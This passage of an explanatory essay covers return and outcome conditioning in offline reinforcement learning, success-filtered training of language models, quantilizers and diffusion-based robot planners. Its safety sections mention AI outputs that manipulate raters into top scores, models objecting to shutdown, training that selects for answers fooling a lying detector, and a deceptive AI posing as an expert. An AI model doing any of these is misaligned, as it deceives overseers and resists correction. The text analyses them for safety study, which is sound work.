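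All of these repairs bring back forecasts of what a way of acting earns on average, which return conditioning was supposed to avoid. Dichotomy of Control goes furthest because it compares the forecasts and picks the best, which makes it a planner by the definition used here.

### How much chance is too much?

Few environments are perfectly predictable, so it matters how quickly the method degrades. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give three conditions under which plain return conditioning comes close to its target. The requested return has to appear in the records often enough, each action has to have nearly the same result every time, and the target has to go down by each reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer. The shortfall is then limited by

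target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the probability of the requested return in the records, and H is the number of steps, each of which earns between 0 and 1.

With no randomness, ε is zero and the model gets exactly the return the user asked for. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose a game has ten steps and a maximum score of 10, and the user asks for a return that 10% of the recorded players achieved. If one step in a thousand has an unexpected outcome, the shortfall could be as large as 1.2 points. If one step in a hundred does, the limit is 12 points, which is more than the maximum score, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee. A real system may do much better than this worst case, though Brandfonbrener and colleagues give small examples where the shortfall is about as large as the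 formula allows.

They also found a case where return conditioning needs an impractical amount of data even though nothing is random. A player first picks one of two routes. On the good route, one action earns a full point, but the recorded player chose it only one time in ten. On the bad route, one action earns half a point, and the player chose it half the time. Scoring five points takes five rare choices on the good route or ten common ones on the bad route, and the second happens more often. So a model conditioned on a modest score tends to take the bad route. Only the good route can produce scores above half the number of steps, and in a 20-step game fewer than about one record in ten billion contains such a score. A value-based method avoids this problem because it learns from single steps and doesn't need a record of a whole successful game.

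Upside-down reinforcement learning was meant to be repeated, with the trained program playing again and training on its new games. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues show in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) that this loop can make a good policy worse. Their example has two goals and two actions, with one action matched to each goal. Each action reaches its matching goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time, so the best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time.

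We then relabel that policy's games by where they ended. Of the games that ended at the first goal, 40% came from attempts at the second goal that missed. Retraining treats these misses as good examples of how to reach the first goal. The new policy therefore takes the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A policy that ignored the goal would get 50%. Further rounds leave the rate at 52%, however much data one collects. This is compatible with Russo's proof that conditioning on one fixed kind of success can't make a policy worse, because here attempts at one goal serve as examples for another. Štrupl and colleagues point out that Schmidhuber had reserved this loop for environments without chance, but later versions used it in random ones.

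### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Besides mistaking luck in future events for skill, a system can make a related error about facts that were settled before it acted. In the prize-or-frog example from Ortega and colleagues, the model treated its own random choice of a box as evidence about where the prize was. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more familiar example. Human drivers hear the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. A self-driving car that learned from their driving but doesn't get the forecast could treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is free of ice.

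They also study a game with five slot machines, based on an example from Ortega and colleagues, where the error can be calculated. One machine is special and pays out three times in four, while the others pay out one time in four. An expert who knows which machine is special uses it for 60% of plays and each of the others for 10%. An imitator without that knowledge has to start with a guess. If it tries the first machine and wins nothing, the chance that this machine is special should fall from 20% to about 8%. But the expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the special one, and the imitator treats its own guess as if the expert had made it. This outweighs the loss, so its estimate rises to 33%. Imitators trained in the ordinary way did tend to repeat their first choice.

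As with the boxes, the remedy is to count only an action's results as evidence. The error is largest when the expert's choices reveal a lot and the results reveal little. Ortega and colleagues begin with an imagined restaurant chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction to tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again the next time someone asks about the menu. They suggest that language models can make the same error, since a sentence the model has just made up becomes part of the text it conditions on.

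Choosing a target return can have the same effect before the system acts. If drivers get their best times on dry days, conditioning on an excellent time makes the model treat a dry road as more probable and drive accordingly, even when the road is icy. A forecaster who only watches a human driver avoids this error, because the driver's speed is real evidence about the road.

### Plans that need other people to say yes

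A language model doesn't face this kind of chance while it writes. If the goal is a property of the text itself, such as rhyming, knowing that the text met it gives no information about outside events, and the theorem's condition holds. But whether a plan reduces road deaths depends on the weather, the budget and what other people decide, and none of that happens until somebody carries out the plan.

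Suppose a road plan needs separate agreements from five parties, such as the county and a landowner, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing. The plan works about 17% of the time. A model conditioned on the town having met its target, and asked how the town did it, will describe all five parties agreeing. That description is accurate for the towns where the plan worked, but a council that follows it has an 83% chance of meeting a refusal, and the description doesn't cover what to do then.

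Paster and colleagues expect other agents to be the biggest source of randomness in real settings. In their Connect Four game, stacking pieces in the right-hand column wins if the opponent fails to block it, so the plan relies on the opponent's mistake. The records of won games contain many examples of this plan working. Text written by people probably has a similar bias, since people are more likely to write up projects that succeeded than projects that stalled because a landowner refused.

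To check a plan, the user can give it to the model without the condition that it succeeded and ask how likely it is to work if a town adopts it. This is an action-conditioned forecast, and a good forecaster would answer 17%. The user could also borrow ESPER's approach and ask for the kind of plan that works nine times in ten, instead of a plan that worked. Both methods require the model to have learned about failed plans, which may be scarce in its training text.

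They also select for reliability, and the most reliable plan may not need anyone's agreement. In the road example, that could be a harmless plan, such as a junction design that fits on land the town already owns, or it could mean starting work before the landowner hears about it. A plan sampled given success assumes the landowner will consent, so it fails if the landowner refuses, whereas a plan chosen because it nearly always works may succeed anyway, unless the council has made consent part of the goal.

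## Language models trained on their own successes: is conditioning a form of optimisation?

Developers of language models routinely do something close to what the Decision Transformer does: they have a model write many answers to each question, then train it to imitate the ones that succeed. Russo finds this practice, under various names, in the later training of the Llama models, in a method called STaR that keeps the reasoning behind correct answers, and in DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used it to stabilise their reinforcement learning. Another group taught a model to use software tools by training it on the tool calls that helped it predict the text that followed. After such training, the model answers as though it had been conditioned on success, even when the prompt doesn't mention success.

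### How filtering becomes conditioning

Suppose a model is partway through a maths problem. It writes "multiply" next 70% of the time and "divide" 30% of the time. Solutions that multiply at this point are correct 10% of the time, and those that divide are correct 50% of the time. Of 1,000 sampled solutions, 70 multiply and succeed, and 150 divide and succeed. The developers train the model on these 220 and discard the rest.

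To predict the next word in this set as well as possible, the model has to give "divide" a probability of 150/220, or 68%. That is the probability that the original model wrote "divide", given that its solution was right. The same is true of the other words in each solution, so the trained model approximates the success-conditioned policy.

If success depends only on the text, a model that matched these probabilities exactly would never give a wrong answer, because it would sample only from successful answers. Real training falls far short of this. To match the probabilities for a question that asks for the prime factors of a very long number, a network would need to know the factors, which a few hundred filtered samples can't teach it.

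Russo gives a limit on the shortfall. Let Δ be the trained model's extra prediction loss compared with a perfect model, in natural-log units, summed over a whole answer. For text, the two models' success rates then differ by at most √(Δ/2). An extra loss of 0.001 per word over 500 words makes Δ equal to 0.5, so the limit is 50 percentage points. If the loss is a hundred times smaller, the limit is 5 points.

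Filtering also changes how often the model trains on each question. If the model gets an easy question right 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, the easy question supplies eight times as many training examples. Exact conditioning would be unaffected, but a network with limited data learns least about the hard questions, where it most needs to improve.

### What one round achieves

Russo writes the success-conditioned policy as

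π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here π₀ is the old policy and π₊ the new one. Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average chance of success in s under the old policy. The formula is Bayes' rule again, and it gives the same 30.8% for rebuilding a junction in the example of the town that wanted fewer road deaths.

How much this helps depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures that with action-influence, the squared ratio of Q's standard deviation to its average. It is zero if every action works equally well, or if the old policy always does the same thing. The three success rates in the road example have an average of 19.5% and a standard deviation of about 15.1 points, so the action-influence is (15.1/19.5)², or about 0.60.

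Russo proves that two other numbers always equal this one. The first is the relative improvement from using the new policy for the decision at hand and the old policy afterwards. The town's success rate rises from 19.5% to 31.2%, a relative gain of 59.8%. The second is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies, which is the sum over all actions of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability.

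| Measure | Old share | New share | Squared change ÷ old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limits | 60% | 61.5% | 0.0004 |
| Rebuild a junction | 10% | 30.8% | 0.4314 |
| Do nothing | 30% | 7.7% | 0.1659 |
| Total | | | 0.598 |

The equality holds because the new policy multiplies each action's probability by Q/V. Its success rate is therefore the old policy's average of Q², divided by V. The relative improvement over the old success rate, V, is the variance of Q divided by V², which is the action-influence. This is also the χ² divergence, which is the variance of the ratio of new to old probabilities, Q/V.

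Russo then shows that one round of conditioning solves a constrained optimisation problem. For a single decision like the town's, no policy within a χ² distance of the old one set by the action-influence has a higher success rate than the conditioned policy. Always rebuilding a junction would succeed more often, but its χ² distance from the old policy is 9, about fifteen times the limit. For a sequence of decisions, Russo's theorem uses an approximation that weights each situation by how often it arose under the old policy. The true gain in each situation is at least as large as the action-influence there, so exact conditioning never lowers the success rate.

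Conditioning on success may barely raise the success rate, though. Russo's example is a slot machine with two arms, which pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time and wins half its plays. The first arm produces 49.5% of the wins and the second produces 50.5%, so the new policy pulls the arms with those probabilities. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, whereas always pulling the better arm would give 0.505. The action-influence is only 0.0001.

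Russo regards this failure as fairly benign because developers can detect it. They can compute the distance between the old and new models on successful answers they already have, without collecting and grading new ones, and a distance near zero means that the model has barely improved.

Russo also calls the method conservative, because the χ² divergence heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions. If the distance limit were 1, an action that the old policy took one time in a million could rise to about one in a thousand. The same limit on the KL divergence, a distance measure more common in reinforcement learning, would let it rise to nearly one in ten. But conditioning has no fixed distance limit. If the one-in-a-million action is the only one that ever works, the action-influence is about a million, and a single round moves all the probability onto that action.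 The description "conservative" is therefore accurate only when success is common.

### Repeating the round

Developers can sample from the new model, filter again and retrain. In the slot-machine example, each exact round multiplies the odds on the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so even odds become 99 to 1 after about 230 rounds. Convergence is much faster in the town example because the options differ more. Over five rounds, the junction's share rises from 10% to 31%, 59%, 82%, 93% and then 98%. After the fifth round, the success rate is 59%, compared with the 60% a planner would achieve.

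After n rounds of training, the probability of an action is proportional to π₀ × Qⁿ, where π₀ is its initial probability and Q is its probability of success. The same formula tells us how likely it is that a town used a particular measure, given that the measure it used worked in n independent trials in a row. Only Q is raised to the power n, so the prior matters less with each round. With enough rounds, conditioning becomes planning, provided the best action had some initial probability.

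This assumes exact training. Russo leaves open how repeated rounds behave, and warns that progress could stall because nothing forces the model to keep trying different actions. If each round in the slot-machine example used only 100 plays, about 50 of them wins, chance would move the shares by about seven percentage points a round, far more than the half a point that the better arm gains from filtering. Filtering cannot restore an arm once its share reaches zero, and a standard approximation from population genetics suggests that the worse arm would take over completely about a quarter of the time.

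Russo also connects the practice to reinforcement learning. If developers draw fresh samples after every small training step, each step moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy to raise its success rate, and only the step size differs. Training for longer on one batch of successes moves the model toward a conditioned version of the model that produced the batch, whereas constantly refreshing the batch keeps raising the success rate.

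The discussion so far assumes one fixed goal. The example from Štrupl and colleagues, in which missed attempts at one goal became training examples for another, showed that relabelling can make a good policy worse. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues explain why in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) by splitting each round into two steps. The first step pools the actions taken under all the goals, and the second reweights the pool for each goal. Reweighting always improves on the pool, but the pool may be much worse than the policy the system already had for that goal. In their example, with two equally common tasks and one decision, one round lowers the reward by about 13%. They prove that further rounds can keep making the policy worse, and neither more data nor a larger network fixes this.

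Suppose developers train a model to write either gentle or blunt letters on request, and label each letter by how readers found it. A letter that was meant to be blunt but struck readers as gentle then becomes a training example of gentleness. Pooling the letters is harmful here because the two requests call for different words in the same situation. Eysenbach and colleagues note that pooling is harmless if the tasks never lead to the same situations, and can help if they call for similar actions, since each task then benefits from the others' data. Their fix is to start the reweighting from the system's existing policy for each goal instead of from the pool. A user who cares about only one outcome just needs to ask for that outcome whenever collecting new data. If each round is carried out exactly, repeating the process then reaches the best policy.

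### Succeeding by the wrong standard

Russo's guarantee is consistent with the gambling game, in which asking for a good return led the model to take bad bets. The guarantee covers only the event that one conditions on. In that game, a payoff of exactly 1 did become more likely, but the player cared about the average payoff, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The same thing could happen to the town. Suppose its records count a success only if deaths halved within a single year. Such large falls are mostly luck, and they are most common in small places, where a single crash changes the figures a lot. Suppose also that most of the towns that did nothing were small. The rate of these successes might then be 1% for lower speed limits, 2% for a rebuilt junction and 4% for doing nothing. A model conditioned on this kind of success would choose to do nothing 60% of the time, and its chance of reaching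 the real target, a fall of a fifth over three years, would drop from 19.5% to 15%.

Russo gives an exact formula for this effect. The gain from conditioning on a proxy, divided by the gain from conditioning on the real aim, is

√(action-influence for the proxy / action-influence for the aim) × correlation

where the correlation is between how well the actions do by the two standards. In the town, the action-influence is 0.45 for the proxy and 0.598 for the aim, and the correlation is about −0.45. The product is −0.39, which turns a gain of 11.7 points into a loss of 4.5. A proxy can also do better than the real aim, if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply and the correlation stays high.

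Russo offers a way to keep the guarantee for graded returns. Developers can rescale returns to run from 0 to 1 and use each as the probability of counting that trajectory as a success, so a trajectory worth 0.7 goes into the training set 70% of the time. Conditioning on these labels can't lower the average return. This method is slower than keeping only the top scores, which may be why developers usually prefer a threshold. None of this helps if the scores are wrong, as can happen with sensors and software tests.

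### Does conditioning maximise anything?

Russo's theorem describes a policy's chance of success. Another result describes the whole distribution of outputs, and people have used it to argue that conditioning and maximising are nearly the same. It depends on the KL divergence, which for a new distribution Q and a base distribution P is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x))

with the sum taken over all possible outputs x. Suppose we insist that an event E be certain under Q, and otherwise want Q as close to P as possible. For any output in the event, P(x) equals P(E) × P(x | E). Substituting this gives

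KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | E)) + log(1 / P(E))

The last term doesn't depend on Q. The other term is never negative, and is zero only when Q is the conditional distribution. So conditioning makes the event certain while changing the model as little as possible, and the size of the change is log(1/P(E)). The change is about 3 nats for an event with a probability of 1 in 20, and about 14 nats for one with a probability of 1 in a million.

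Reinforcement learning often includes a similar cost. Developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best distribution is then

Q(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward for output x. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative odds among successful outputs unchanged. With β at 0.1, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 96%. As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches exact conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues rely on this connection, which Tomasz Korbak and co-authors set out in 2022, when they count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as another way to condition a model.

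Conditioning need not share the faults of a search for the highest-scoring output, because the maximisation is over distributions and no single output has to maximise anything. A commenter in an online discussion compared two ways of producing a 600-token essay in praise of a company (a token is a word or part of one). The first samples five essays from a language model and keeps the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The second searches every possible text for the best combination of positive sentiment and probability under the model. The commenter expected a reasonable essay from the first method and the word "good" repeated 600 times from the second.

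Nobody in the discussion ran the test, but rough numbers show why the prediction is plausible. Suppose each token of a natural essay has a probability of about 1 in 20. Any particular essay then has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁸⁰, and the model is likely to write a natural essay only because there are so many of them. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 10¹² chance of starting to repeat "good", but that once it starts, each further repetition has a probability of 90%. The full string of repetitions then has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁹, so it is far more probable than any single sensible essay, even though sampling would practically never produce it.

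Putting all the probability on the repeated word incurs a KL penalty of about 91 units. If one in 20 of the model's essays is full of praise, conditioning on praise incurs a penalty of only 3 units and keeps the whole variety of such essays. The penalty applies to the distribution as a whole, so it is large when the model concentrates on any one text. People sometimes misread it as a separate penalty on each improbable output, which would favour the repeated word.

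The person in that discussion who argued for a resemblance accepted most of this, but thought that conditioning a capable enough model on an extremely improbable event could have large and robust effects on the world. The sceptic expected mostly nonsense, because a search for extreme scores tends to find outputs that were scored wrongly. Neither outcome would be reassuring. If only a handful of outputs satisfy the condition, sampling among them is much the same as searching for the best one, and at the limit one can condition on an output having the highest score of all. So whether conditioning behaves like maximisation depends largely on how improbable the event is.

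### How much harm can conditioning add?

The probability of the event also limits how much more dangerous the model can become. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(harm | event) = P(harm and event) / P(event) ≤ P(harm) / P(event)

because harm and the event can't occur together more often than harm occurs at all. If one in a million of a model's outputs is harmful and one in 1,000 satisfies the condition, then at most one in 1,000 of the conditioned outputs is harmful. That worst case arises when every harmful output satisfies the condition.

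The limit explains the pattern in the earlier table of strange and ordinary plans. There, too, one plan in a million was dangerous. For a goal that half of all plans achieve, conditioning can at most double the chance of a dangerous plan. For the goal that nobody had come close to achieving, only about one plan in 90 million worked, so the formula gives an upper limit above 1, which doesn't constrain a probability.

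Repeated filtering weakens this protection. A developer who keeps the best tenth of a model's outputs, retrains the model on them, and does this three times has in effect conditioned on the best thousandth of the original outputs. Each round raises the limit on harm tenfold, so three rounds raise it a thousandfold.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a design for safer AI, the quantilizer, based on a limit to how much conditioning can increase the probability of harm. A quantilizer takes a base distribution that people trust, ranks its outputs by some score, and returns a random output from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser. Because it conditions on an event of probability q, it can make any harm at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The average harm of an output can also increase by at most a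 factor of 1/q, as long as harm is never measured as negative.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer from a language model. The user prompts the model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, samples many descriptions, and keeps one of the best. With a single sample, the result is about as capable and as safe as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. More samples might produce the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or the work of a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

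The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, since whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. It also takes a lot of computation, because picking the best thousandth requires around 1,000 samples and provides only about ten bits of selection, equivalent to halving the options ten times. One commenter replied that the comparison should be with a system that maximises outright, which lacks quantilizing's limit on harm. The commenter also suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs, as developers of language models already do, to avoid drawing so many samples every time.

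How reassuring the limit is depends on the base distribution. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a million is harmful, a tester needs about three million samples with no harmful ones, and must be able to recognise harm. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that the guarantee also needs a cap on how bad an output can be, since a thousandfold increase in a one-in-a-million risk is safe for a minor error but not for a catastrophe. I think these objections rule out treating the formula as a safety guarantee, though it is still useful for seeing when a condition is too strict.

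### Is a conditioned predictor safer than a model trained on ratings?

Developers also have to choose between conditioning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards high ratings. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, disagrees in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thinks RLHF is probably no less safe than conditioning when the models are equally useful, though he is uncertain and expects the difference to be small.

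A commenter on the post defended conditioning because it uses a model's picture of the world without altering it. A model trained on ordinary text has learned what our world is like, and most things that happen in our world are fairly safe. RLHF changes that picture, for example by making the model predict a world like ours but with more polite conversations. Since politeness is connected to many other things, the commenter expected such changes to spread through the model in unpredictable ways.

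Christiano replied that predicting ordinary web text probably isn't a good way to get things done. He argued that to get useful work from a model, people would have to condition it on something like a future AI having written the text, or an action having led to a desired consequence. He considered such conditions "radically less safe" than having a model imitate people who demonstrate a task in the laboratory. He thought that if they did make the model more capable, they would also bring back almost all the difficulties of RLHF. He granted that imitation has the simple advantage that an imitator won't deliberately do what the demonstrator wouldn't, while a model trained on ratings may find creative and harmful ways to get high ratings.

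The formulas support part of each position. With a yes-or-no reward and a KL penalty, reinforcement learning and conditioning lead to the same distribution, so neither can produce safer outputs than the other. With graded ratings, they can lead to different distributions. Suppose one output in 1,000 rates 7 or more, nearly all of these rate exactly 7, and everything else rates 0. One output in a million manipulates the rater into giving a 10. The table compares the results of ideal training.

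| Method | Manipulative outputs |
|---|---|
| Condition on a rating of at least 7 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.25 | 99% |

Conditioning does better here because it doesn't favour a 10 over other ratings that meet the condition. But a user who conditions on a rating of 10 gets only manipulative outputs, which is Christiano's point about ambitious conditions.

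The evidence available at the time didn't settle much. Critics of RLHF often cited a loss of variety in the outputs of one OpenAI model, until others pointed out that OpenAI had trained that model to imitate good examples, without reinforcement learning. Critics also cited outputs in which models objected to being shut down. Researchers had found similar outputs from large models trained without RLHF, and Christiano didn't accept such outputs as evidence that RLHF makes deception more likely.

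Another commenter argued that the two kinds of model differ internally. A conditioned predictor might portray a dangerous character without having the goal of making that character succeed, but a model trained on ratings might acquire goals of its own and end up "fighting" its developers. Christiano objected that both models produce actions expected to have certain effects, and that the distinction felt like "anthropomorphizing or magical thinking". He asked what developers could do with one model that they couldn't do with the other.

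The commenter answered with a thought experiment about two models. Developers train the first to pass a detector that checks its internal activity for signs of lying, and train the second only to copy the first one's outputs. The two models write identical text, but the detector should give the first a better score for honesty, because training has shaped its internal activity to score well. The detector's readings of the second model would be more trustworthy.

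This is a reasonable answer to Christiano's question, and it also applies to filtered training. If developers use the detector to decide which answers count as successes, and repeatedly train the model on those answers, they select for answers that get past the detector. They would have to test whether the model's internal activity would also change to suit the detector, as in the first model.

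## Robots that generate a route to a goal

When a model is trained on recordings of a robot, conditioning it on an outcome produces movements instead of text. The user specifies where the robot should end up, and the model generates a route there. Researchers first built such systems in 2021 and 2022. Newer robots keep parts of those designs, but many forecast the result of each possible move and then choose among the forecasts.

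### One model, three ways of sampling it

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a small transformer, the Trajectory Transformer, on recorded situations, actions and rewards. They rounded every number to one of a fixed set of values, so that each recording became a string of symbols, and trained the model to predict the next symbol. It could forecast a simulated humanoid's movements convincingly for 100 steps, while a standard step-by-step model's forecasts went wrong after a few dozen.

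To control a robot, they used beam search, a method from language processing that extends several partial sequences at once and keeps the best few. The behaviour depends on what counts as best:

- If the search keeps the most probable sequences, the robot imitates whoever made the recordings. On two simulated robots, this slightly beat the experts' reference score.
- If the string starts with the desired final situation, the search finds a probable sequence that leads to it. This is outcome conditioning. In a floor plan of four rooms, it took the robot to chosen goals without using any rewards.
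- If the search keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward, it becomes a search over forecasts. On nine standard tests this averaged 78.9, against 74.7 for the Decision Transformer.

The goal-reaching version needs training strings with the final situation moved to the front, so it differs in training as well as sampling. The reward-seeking version also keeps some of the base distribution, because the actions it considers come from the model itself. Janner, Li and Levine chose this deliberately, because a large prediction error can look like a large reward, so a search over arbitrary actions tends to find the ones whose results the model predicts wrongly.

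### Denoising a whole route

Generating a route one step at a time is awkward when the ending is fixed, because the first step has to suit the last. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a system that generates all the steps together. Diffuser is a diffusion model, the type of model used in many image generators. The researchers added random noise to recorded trajectories and trained a neural network to predict that noise. To generate a new trajectory, Diffuser starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

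Diffuser stores a trajectory as a grid, with one column for each moment and rows for the robot's situation and action. When the user wants a high return, each round of denoising works as follows:

1. The network turns the noisy grid into a slightly cleaner one, μ.
2. A second network estimates the return, and the program calculates how a small change to each number in the grid would affect that estimate.
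3. The program shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the estimate, then adds a little fresh noise.
4. It overwrites the first situation with the robot's actual one.

Steps 2 and 3 are called guidance. In symbols, the program draws the next grid from a normal distribution with variance Σ and mean

μ + α × Σ × ∇J(μ)

where J is the estimated return, ∇J is its rate of change with respect to each number, and α sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose one of the numbers is the robot's position halfway along the route. The network's cleaner value is 2 metres, and the estimated return rises by 3 points per metre. With α at 1 and a variance of 0.04, guidance moves the position by 0.04 × 3, or 12 centimetres. Near the end of the process, when the variance might be 0.0004, the same slope moves it by about a millimetre. Guidance therefore has most of its effect while the route is still vague.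 Once the grid is clean, the robot carries out the first action, and the program generates a new route from wherever the robot now is.

The program can plan a route to a particular place without a second network. After every round of denoising, it overwrites the first column with the start and the last with the goal, and the denoising fills in the rest, much as photo software fills a hole in a picture. With or without the second network, the target distribution is the base distribution times a factor for how well a trajectory fits the request, as in the calculation for the town. The user can change that factor without retraining the model.

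Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, generates only the situations. A separate network then works out which action leads from each situation to the next. The desired return goes into the model as a label, and the researchers left the label blank in part of the training, so the network learned to predict noise with and without it. The program combines the two predictions:

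noise estimate = ε(blank) + ω × (ε(label) − ε(blank))

Setting ω to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Larger values increase the label's effect, making the distribution roughly P(trajectory) × P(label | trajectory)^ω. Filtering on success ω times gives the same formula, so strong guidance brings sampling closer to picking the best option. On the same nine tests, Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 and Diffuser averaged 75.3. Nearly all those tests have predictable outcomes, so the Decision Transformer's problem with lucky outcomes rarely arises for either system.

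### Forecasting each move instead

*Grounded World Model* scores candidate movements against an instruction. Its predictor forecasts the outcome of each movement without receiving the instruction, which the program uses only to compare the forecasts. The program is a planner by construction, since it searches over forecasts.

On 288 simulated tasks with new pictures and instructions, the system succeeded 87% of the time. The researchers also trained ten models that go straight from an image and an instruction to an action. These averaged 90% on their training tasks but 22% on the new ones. On the new tasks they still moved smoothly, but they often took the wrong cube or put it in the wrong place. The comparison favours search somewhat, because the recorded motions the system chose from were already suitable for the new tasks. On a real robot arm, with candidate motions from a motion-planning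 program, the system completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks.

LAGO combines the two designs. Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, trained a single network that forecasts the next situation when given an action. When given an instruction and a fraction such as 0.5, the same network generates what the scene should look like halfway through the task, which is outcome conditioning. LAGO generates several of these intermediate scenes, then searches for actions whose forecast results pass close to them. It repeats both steps as the robot moves.

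The intermediate scenes come from demonstrations, while the forecasts come from 50,000 recorded steps of mediocre behaviour. On long routes that curve around hazards, LAGO succeeded more than twice as often as a network that copied the demonstrators' actions. One likely reason is that the demonstrated routes avoid the hazards, so the intermediate scenes do too, and the search only has to find a way from one scene to the next.

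### Routes through walls

A learned model gives some impossible routes a small probability, and conditioning on reaching the goal can make them common. Suppose one generated route in 10,000 reaches a distant room properly, and three in 10,000 reach it by passing through a wall. If the model is conditioned on reaching the room, three quarters of its routes will go through a wall. Exact conditioning would never produce an impossible route, because such a route has zero probability. This problem was milder in the gambling game, because the luck its model relied on did sometimes happen.

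A common cause of failure in long routes is averaging two good options. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, studied systems that build a long route from overlapping short segments. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. If one segment goes left and the next goes right, averaging them where they overlap sends the robot into the pillar. If each of ten segments picked a side at random, all nine joins would match only one time in 512. Real segments influence one another, so they do better than that, but longer routes still fail more often.

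In a large simulated maze, between 15% and 60% of the routes from a 2025 system called CompDiffuser avoided the walls, depending on the task. Lee and colleagues fixed many of the bad routes by testing how much a route changes when noise is added and then removed. A route that resembles the training data comes back almost unchanged, while one that falls between two corridors shifts towards one of them. They guided the system towards routes that change less, and penalised neighbouring segments that don't match where they overlap. Together, the two methods raised the success rate of a simulated four-legged robot from 67% to 89%.

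Information about obstacles helps too. In *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026), two earlier learned planners produced collision-free routes 39.8% and 36.7% of the time on cluttered maps that were new to them, while a model that received the obstacles' geometry during denoising did so 65.2% of the time. The robot must also be able to carry out the route. *Grounding Generative Policies in Physics* (2026) treats three requirements separately: the robot must be able to reach each position, the path must be clear, and the robot's controller must be able to follow it.

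Generating many routes and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward doesn't solve this. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) notes that the score measures how desirable a route is in the long run, so the highest-scoring route may begin with a step the robot cannot take. Decision Diffuser can hide the problem, because its action network outputs an action for any two situations, even if no action leads from one to the other. A search over forecasts starts from actions instead. If the candidates are all movements the robot can make, a bad forecast leads to a poor choice, but one the robot can still carry out.

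### Getting there without knocking anything over

A search over forecasts can still fail if the score leaves out something the user cares about, as the wish to the Outcome Pump did. Xie, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ForeSay* with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object it was already holding into a basket without disturbing the basket or anything else. They counted a placement as unsafe if any other object moved more than a centimetre or turned more than 15 degrees.

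At each decision, the program forecasts the results of 500 possible moves of up to 7.5 centimetres. For each move, it adds a score for how close the move brings the object to a release point above the basket and a score for how well the forecast matches a target, such as a picture of the finished task. The researchers ran 264 trials on 88 layouts. When they replayed the trials using only the distance to the release point, the robot finished 30 placements and disturbed something in every trial.

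The next table shows what happened when they added different targets. All four versions used the same predictor and the same release point.

| Target for the forecasts | Safe placements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the finished task, compared in the predictor's own features | 94 | 35.6% |
| The same picture, compared in features shared by images and text | 185 | 70.1% |
| Sentences about the desired next view | 222 | 84.1% |
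| Pictures of an intermediate stage, then of the finished task | 228 | 86.4% |

The goal picture shows the finished task with the other objects in their proper places, but the first method of comparison gave those objects very little weight. It averages the differences over 256 patches of the image, and the obstacles on the route typically cover about seven of these. When Xie and colleagues compared only those patches, the score better separated moves that would hit an obstacle from moves that wouldn't. So the forecasts contained some information about collisions, but averaging over the whole image diluted it.

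The second comparison adds a small network that translates the forecasts into the features of SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. This increased the number of safe placements, but the gain varied a lot between training runs. In replayed trials, three separately trained versions of the network gave 137, 168 and 202 safe placements, compared with 97 using the predictor's own features.

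In the third version, a language model used the current camera image before each move to describe what the next view should look like. It was told to describe the object as separate from anything nearby while the object was still far from the basket, so its descriptions included part of what the user wanted left alone. Much of their advantage over the single picture probably came from covering the next stage as well as the final one, since pictures of both stages worked about as well as the descriptions. However, those pictures required an earlier successful run in the same layout.

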